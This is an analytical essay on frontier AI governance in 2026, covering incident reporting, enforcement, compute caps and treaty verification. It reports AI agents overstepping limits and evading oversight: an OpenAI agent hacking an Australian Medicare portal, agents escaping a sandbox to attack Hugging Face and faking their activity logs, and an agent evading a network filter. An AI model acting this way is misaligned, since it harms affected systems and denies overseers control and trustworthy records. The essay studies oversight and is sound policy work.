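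Requiring more tests could add to the danger. Evaluators find out what a model can do by removing most of its safeguards, as the EU's Code of Practice expects, and running it thousands of times on hard tasks. A government that mandates such tests should also regulate the places where they happen, as it would a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers would be a reasonable first draft of a law, but for now the company can relax them when it is in a hurry. A law could apply them to every developer and evaluator, require real-time monitoring of any test that uses a model without its normal safeguards, and make testers report an escape even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to cover government testers, since AISI's evaluation reached the public internet.

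Such rules would reduce accidents, but they would still rely on security measures that a sufficiently capable model might get past. If a model could do irreparable damage by escaping once, it may be safer not to train it until those measures improve. OpenAI accepted a limited version of this argument when it delayed its largest planned training run after the July attack.

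## Are the rules followed and enforced?

Stricter rules on tests and incident reports would help only if developers followed them and somebody checked. The record so far is short because California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier models in August 2026.

### Grades for the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was the quality of their safety frameworks. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades.

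| Company | Overall grade (A = 4.0) | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

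The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release the model. Mistral and Z.ai had promised to publish frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, but the Institute was still asking both to publish a full one. Four of the companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

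The Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it isn't neutral, but outside reviewers did the grading. The four companies that skipped the survey also have the four lowest scores. They may be the least careful, or the reviewers may have had less information about them. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which seems to count against the view that strict law makes companies careful. But the evidence predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so the grades are more useful as a baseline for later comparison than as a measure of whether the law works.

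The grades also don't measure compliance, since a company can break a strong framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gaps that all developers share may exist because the technical methods aren't ready. That could explain the missing numerical thresholds, but it can't explain why a company hasn't decided who may stop a release.

SB 53 gives nobody access to the internal records needed to check whether companies obey it. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified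 compliance. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California receives some information that the public doesn't, including regular summaries of risks from internal use. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. That depends largely on whether officials read the summaries and ask questions.

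### The Medicare portal

The best test of incident reporting so far comes from Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

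OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman earlier that month, about a week before the government received formal notice.

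OpenAI said in an email that the model had read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Prime Minister Albanese called the direct consequences "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reports that the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Head Topics says that the model broke no current Australian law.

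White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such intrusions. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose them.

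The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with five other government bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it didn't publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The government hasn't yet chosen a reporting deadline, but it is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time.

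### What a deadline would have changed

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the existing rules would have set these deadlines:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours from having reason to believe an incident occurred | 15 August | No, because it takes effect in 2027, and its definitions follow California's |
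| EU Code of Practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Arguable |

The EU case is open to dispute because the agent was internal and the AI Act exempts some research. The victim was also outside the EU, while the Act's duties concern systemic risks at EU level. The Commission could answer that a model able to hack an Australian government portal could also hack one in the EU.

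Even if all three rules had applied, none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI would have reported to officials in California, New York and Brussels, who might not have passed the reports on. A country that wants to be told when an agent attacks its systems therefore needs its own reporting law or an agreement with the developer's home government.

The deadlines would also have saved less time than they seem to. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach, and 54 of those days passed before the company recorded it. Under New York's rule, the fastest of the three, the notice would have come 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the agent got in. Better monitoring of internal agents could have saved more time than any deadline that starts when the company notices a breach. Speed matters because other attackers may find the same flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony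 Burke, said the usual gap between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics.

### California's first year

California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

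KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law didn't cover the escape: the attack caused no injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because SB 53's exclusion covers evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, which is one of the law's four kinds of reportable incident. The state would still have to find that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But Snow gave his answer before METR's report came out, so the question is worth reconsidering.

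Senator Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill SB 1047, believes it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has relied on other powers. In February he told Reuters that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images made without people's consent. In September he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, says he is watching whether the industry complies with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil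 rights law. He can also invoke a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments in return for his approval of its restructuring. California sued OpenAI in November, but a judgment may be a long way off.

A state can start this kind of case without a frontier AI law. Alabama has no such law, but the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". General laws let officials act after an attack, but they don't specify in advance how a developer should isolate a test.

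### Brussels asks questions

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is four for each company in the Future of Life Institute's index. The engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work in April outnumber the unit by about four to one.

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler also reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Mätzler, whose firm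 represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

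On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

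OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, and the Commission had imposed no penalty by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information", so it hasn't yet used its power to test models in either case.

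The proceedings would have to settle whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during internal testing, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as an open question. The companies can point to the exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission would probably answer that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during that research. The Commission's argument seems the better one for any model that the company also sells in the EU, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. It is weaker for a research model that the company never meant to release, and most of the agents at Hugging Face were copies of such a model.

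### What China's numbers leave out

China's public list of filed services shows that many companies comply, but it doesn't show how many fail to. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many unfiled models officials found in their 2025 inspections and how many services they shut down.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative. They describe leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". If they are right, Chinese developers may do little more than the filing rules require, and those rules barely mention catastrophic risk.

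### Too young, or always behind?

Supporters of the present laws can say it is too early to judge them. The AI Office used its powers within three weeks. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, Illinois's audits start in 2028, and Australia hasn't introduced its bill. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early implementation choices, such as how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports, to shape the system for years. On this view, regulators need more staff, clearer definitions and a few test cases.

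The other reading is that regulators will always lag behind companies that report on themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, partly supports this. Its signatories, who include Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, say that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

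More time and staff would solve some of these problems. A larger AI Office could repeat more tests, and California's legislature could lower its reporting threshold next year. But more staff reading companies' reports won't help when a company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and Anthropic searched its old records only after OpenAI's announcement. For incidents like these, the second reading is more convincing, unless regulators or independent evaluators get direct access to records of what agents do.

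Enforcement has also fallen mainly on companies that disclosed incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions from Brussels after publishing accounts of theirs. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had no incidents. If only companies that disclose incidents face subpoenas, a cautious lawyer will advise against disclosure. Australia's plan to protect companies that report on time would help, but only if companies that hide incidents run a real risk of being caught.

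### Measuring the gap

The number of unreported incidents would do most to decide between the two readings, and there is a way to estimate it. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Regulators could do something similar with two separate searches for incidents:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ is the number of incidents the developer reported, n₂ the number an independent evaluator found in the same records, and m the number on both lists. If a developer reported 20 incidents and the evaluator found ten, five of which were on the developer's list, there were probably about 40 in all, of which the developer reported half. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would tend to miss the best-hidden incidents, so the true total would probably be higher.

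A rise in the reported share from half to nearly all by the end of 2028 would mean the regimes only needed more time. If the share stayed at half while regulators hired staff and issued fines, the problem would be the reliance on self-reporting.

Regulators should also publish how long the developer took to notice each serious incident, and how long it then took to report it. In the Medicare case, the developer took 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it. A legal deadline should quickly shorten the reporting delay, but the detection delay will fall only if monitoring improves faster than agents learn to avoid it.

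The AI Office could also repeat a sample of the tests that providers describe in their reports. If it repeated 20 and got similar results in 19, there would be good reason to trust the rest. Large differences in five or six would suggest that companies' own figures aren't reliable enough to justify releasing a model. If the Office hasn't repeated any tests by the end of 2028, it will be much harder to attribute that to the regime being new.

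## Could limits on development be verified and kept?

Like a duty to report incidents, a limit on training works only if someone notices when a company breaks it. A government could probably detect violations within its own country. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, because auditors inside the companies could check how they use their chips. A deal between rival states is much harder to check, because each government would have to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable computers or trust instruments that measure from outside.

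### Counting chips and watching buildings

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months, if each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes use. An installation that large is hard to hide, so verification proposals usually start with the hardware. But a developer evading a limit could spread the run over a year and use only about 8,000 chips.

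*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the chip supply chain register their factories with a central verifier. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a register could track each chip from the production line to its owner. Inspectors could then detect diversion by checking a small random sample. If a state diverted 32,000 of a million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.968^100).

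The register wouldn't help with unlisted chips, such as those sold before it began, smuggled, or made in a secret factory. If it missed 200,000 chips worldwide, those would be enough for six of these training runs at once. Manufacturers already keep sales records, so governments could start a register of new chips fairly quickly, but finding the old ones would take much longer.

Inspectors could also put cameras in data centres. Operators already use cameras, but inspectors would probably want to install their own. The cameras would show whether anyone was removing chips, swapping in unregistered ones or changing the cables between them, but not what the chips were calculating. The equipment is ready. The obstacle is political, because data centres hold model weights and other secrets, and a foreign inspector could be a spy.

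Embedded evaluators can see much more, since they can read a company's internal records. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They are a good way to check American companies, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American non-profit's report on an American laboratory, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese report on a Chinese laboratory.

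### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas customer demand follows the time of day. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), claims only that such monitoring can provide "some clues". The sensors exist, but an operator could smooth out the pattern with batteries or mix training with customer traffic. Reinforcement learning is even harder to spot, because the model spends much of it generating answers, just as it does for customers.

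The draft treaty therefore also lists limits on how fast chips can communicate. If a model has 400 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full set of updates is 800 gigabytes and takes about 1.8 hours to send over a link limited to one gigabit per second. In a training run with 100,000 updates, the transfers alone would take 20 years. The same link could still deliver an answer to a customer immediately, because the answer is only a few kilobytes.

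That would allow use but might not prevent training, because researchers have already trained smaller models by letting groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. If the groups combined results every 500 updates, the transfers in this example would take 15 days. A limit designed for today's training methods could fail against a method invented to get around it.

Companies that rent out computing power could report their biggest customers. California's SB 1047 would have required them to identify such customers, but not to report them routinely. These companies already meter their customers' use for billing, so reporting could begin soon. It would reveal an unknown company that suddenly rented 30,000 chips, but not a laboratory that used its own data centres or split its work among several providers under different names.

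Mechanisms built into the chips could check the most, but they are the least ready. The simplest would locate a chip by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. These checks would detect smuggling but not forbidden training.

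A more ambitious mechanism would record what kind of work a chip had done, or let an international body switch the chip off remotely. MIRI's draft includes remote deactivation and the retrofitting of existing chips. But a state that owns a chip can open and tamper with it in a laboratory, and a mechanism that reliably survives this is still a research goal. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would develop better ways to monitor chips.

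In the meantime, MIRI proposes that if the technical body can't be sure that chips aren't doing forbidden work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or some other approved method must confirm that they stay off. This rule is blunt but consistent with MIRI's view of the danger, and inspectors could carry it out more easily than any other part of the plan. But poor verification technology would then harm ordinary users. A hospital could lose an existing AI service because nobody could prove what else the same data centre was doing.

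Supporters of a treaty can answer that a cheat has to get past every detection method. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a secret training run and worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5%. That would deter a government that mainly feared exposure. But that chance of detection might not be high enough if, as MIRI believes, a single successful run could cause a catastrophe.

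### A cap that loosens every year

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training compute would weaken, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap of C permits, after t years, what would originally have taken

C × r^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer under a cap of 10^26 FLOP could after two years match a model that once needed 9 × 10^26. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure is 3.6 × 10^27. A government that set its cap at one-tenth of the dangerous level would have about two years in the first case, and 15 months in the second, before a developer could build a dangerous model within the cap.

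The government could lower the cap to keep up. After two years it would have to be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 2.8 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate. The smallest forbidden three-month run would then need about 3,600 or 900 chips, respectively, instead of 32,000, and 900 chips draw little more than one megawatt. Faster chips would reduce these chip counts further. So the cap either gets too loose or becomes much harder to verify, because inspectors would need to find smaller clusters each year.

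Improvements made after pre-training make limits even harder to verify. A company can give a finished model better tools, or let it use more computing power on each question, without further training. It can also improve the model with reinforcement learning, which California's definition would count but inspectors looking for big training clusters might not notice.

AI systems that do research could also speed up this erosion. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The estimate doesn't measure training efficiency. But if AI also doubled the speed of progress in efficiency,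 the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and after two years the 10^26 cap would permit what once took 8.1 × 10^27.

Those who want limits have several answers. Anthropic's proposal for regulation would review its compute threshold at least once a year and eventually replace it with thresholds for what models can do, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and tighten companies' compute allowances if the score rose too quickly. Some tests would be private so that companies couldn't train for them. These corrections are sensible, but they make the limit depend again on tests, which are vulnerable to cheating and can miss hidden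 abilities.

MIRI would ban research that makes training more efficient. The ban would target efficiency gains directly, but a new idea can fit in a short document, and no camera or power meter can detect two people discussing it. A cap would slow such research indirectly, since researchers usually need many experiments to find out which ideas work. A cap is therefore most useful for gaining a few years, and much less useful as the basis of a permanent ban.

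### Would China join?

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that China's foreign ministry called the proposals in Amodei's September essay "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The hostile tone isn't surprising, since the essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* adds that China has no plans to slow its own development.

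White also notes that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. This gives advocates of a treaty some hope, because governments sign arms agreements out of self-interest and Beijing evidently fears some of the same systems that they do. But a government worried about its hold on power might control AI more tightly at home and continue to build it.

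In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the US announcement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both promised a "next exchange" in or by November. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' negotiators had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month.

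US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two leaders would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

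Trump and Xi met on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a formal session of its own.

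None of this limits development. The military promise would also be extremely hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

The warning channel is more practical, and it could build some of the trust and expertise that inspections would need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff for this work. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. In the same VOA report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the limit of what the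 US-China relationship allows.

### Restricting a rival without asking

The United States can slow Chinese developers through export controls on chips, without an agreement or inspections of Chinese data centres. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American halt longer than that would need either China's participation or controls strong enough to hold China back as well.

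On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tried to close a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. Meanwhile, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be allowed to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

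Infocom reports that Amodei has asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act as part of the annual defence bill. He also wants to stop people in China from using data centres remotely and to block exports of chipmaking equipment. At the same time, he supports talks with Beijing and has praised the new warning channel.

The two policies partly conflict. Controls may give China a reason to negotiate, but they also push it to make its own chips, which would have no American location checks and would appear in a shared register only if Beijing chose to list them. Controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a joint slowdown isn't a trick. Anyone who thinks a treaty is essential should probably offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, while anyone who thinks a treaty is hopeless should keep them all.

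### A board for the rest of the world

Canada has proposed an international body, the Technology Stability Board, based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate AI models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

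In September, Canada and 19 other countries asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models passed certain thresholds. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that, on the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. None of the signatories she names is home to any of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded.

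The EU has renewed its own push for a global pact since the American midterm elections and hopes Congress will be more receptive than the president, according to Uuk. But Solomon, who called the board urgent, didn't directly answer on 3 December when reporters asked whether it would definitely be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). A board could still be useful without US participation. It could develop inspection methods and train people to use them, both of which would take years to arrange after a crisis. But its recommendations couldn't stop an American or Chinese training run.

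### When companies stopped themselves

The companies have shown that parts of frontier development can stop at short notice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced these halts to training:

| Company and date | Reason | What stopped | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | OpenAI's own decision; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
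| OpenAI, September | A training agent evaded a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, not a particular incident | Pre-training of its next frontier model | A January start, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |

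OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model was already finished. On 1 December, AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had presumably resumed at least some of the work it stopped in September.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of pacing so far, because the company acted before an accident and said what it would use the extra time for. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long halt would cost.

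But six weeks is a small share of a year, and the company is working at about twice its earlier speed. If METR's estimate holds, the remaining 46 weeks would still produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay also covers only pre-training, so researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better methods.

In all three cases, the company decided what to stop, whether its safeguards were good enough and when to continue. The cases are useful evidence that a short halt is technically and commercially possible, but much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for a year while a competitor took their customers.

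Anthropic's earlier promises are a warning on that point. In its 2023 safety framework, the company promised to define the next level of danger before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its third-level (ASL-3) protections, without having defined the fourth level in the detail it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's reply that the 2023 text was "outdated" because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

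In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new framework, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, it delayed a training run anyway. Supporters of legal limits can fairly argue that Anthropic wanted to be careful but wouldn't promise to stop alone, and that a law binding its competitors would remove that reason for hesitating.

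### Gene splicing and nuclear tests

Scientists once agreed to pause some experiments with a promising technology and, as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the early fears had been too great. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made with the technology.

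The 1974 halt is a good precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose, but the comparison with AI fails on money and containment. The researchers of 1974 worked in a few laboratories, mostly with public funds, and the institution that wrote the rules also paid for much of the research. None of them had a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to protect. They could also restart safely with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

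Nuclear testing is a better comparison for rival states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They didn't ban underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, and they carried out hundreds more. France and China didn't sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

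The governments therefore banned what they could detect from a distance and kept doing the rest. An AI treaty might likewise ban the largest training clusters but not smaller or better hidden work. The 1963 treaty was still useful because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and a partial ban on AI development would still be useful too.

Supporters of a treaty can also point to the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996. It hasn't entered into force, because several required countries haven't ratified it. But in the following 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have exploded nuclear devices. A global network of seismic and other sensors made secret tests risky even without a binding treaty.

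A nuclear test ban is easier to verify than a limit on AI training. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and no business produces the same signal by accident, whereas a forbidden training run can look like a data centre serving customers. A test ban is also easier to keep, because states that stopped testing kept the weapons they already had and their companies didn't lose a profitable product.

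### Trying to cheat on purpose

Engineers could test how well verification works before any government signs a treaty. One team would try to hide a training run of an agreed size among ordinary customer traffic in a working data centre. Another team would try to find it using only the instruments a treaty would allow. The hiding team should include people who know how to disguise power use and train models with little communication between chips. Some trials should contain no hidden run, to count false alarms.

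If the inspectors found the run in all 30 trials, the true rate of missed runs could still be almost 10%, but Amodei and others who call a pause infeasible would need a better reason than the difficulty of verification. If the inspectors found it in only half the trials, supporters of a treaty would have to defend switching off every data centre that inspectors couldn't clear, or accept that some runs would go undetected.

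Researchers should also measure each year how much compute it takes to match a fixed older model. If the amount falls threefold a year, officials could keep a cap useful by revising it annually. If AI research speeds the decline to tenfold a year or more, a cap would probably go out of date while diplomats were still negotiating the next one.

The United States and China could first test their willingness to cooperate on something smaller than inspections. The next time an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other, the government of the agent's home country could use the new channel to report the attack before the victim finds it. If the two governments won't share that information, they are very unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
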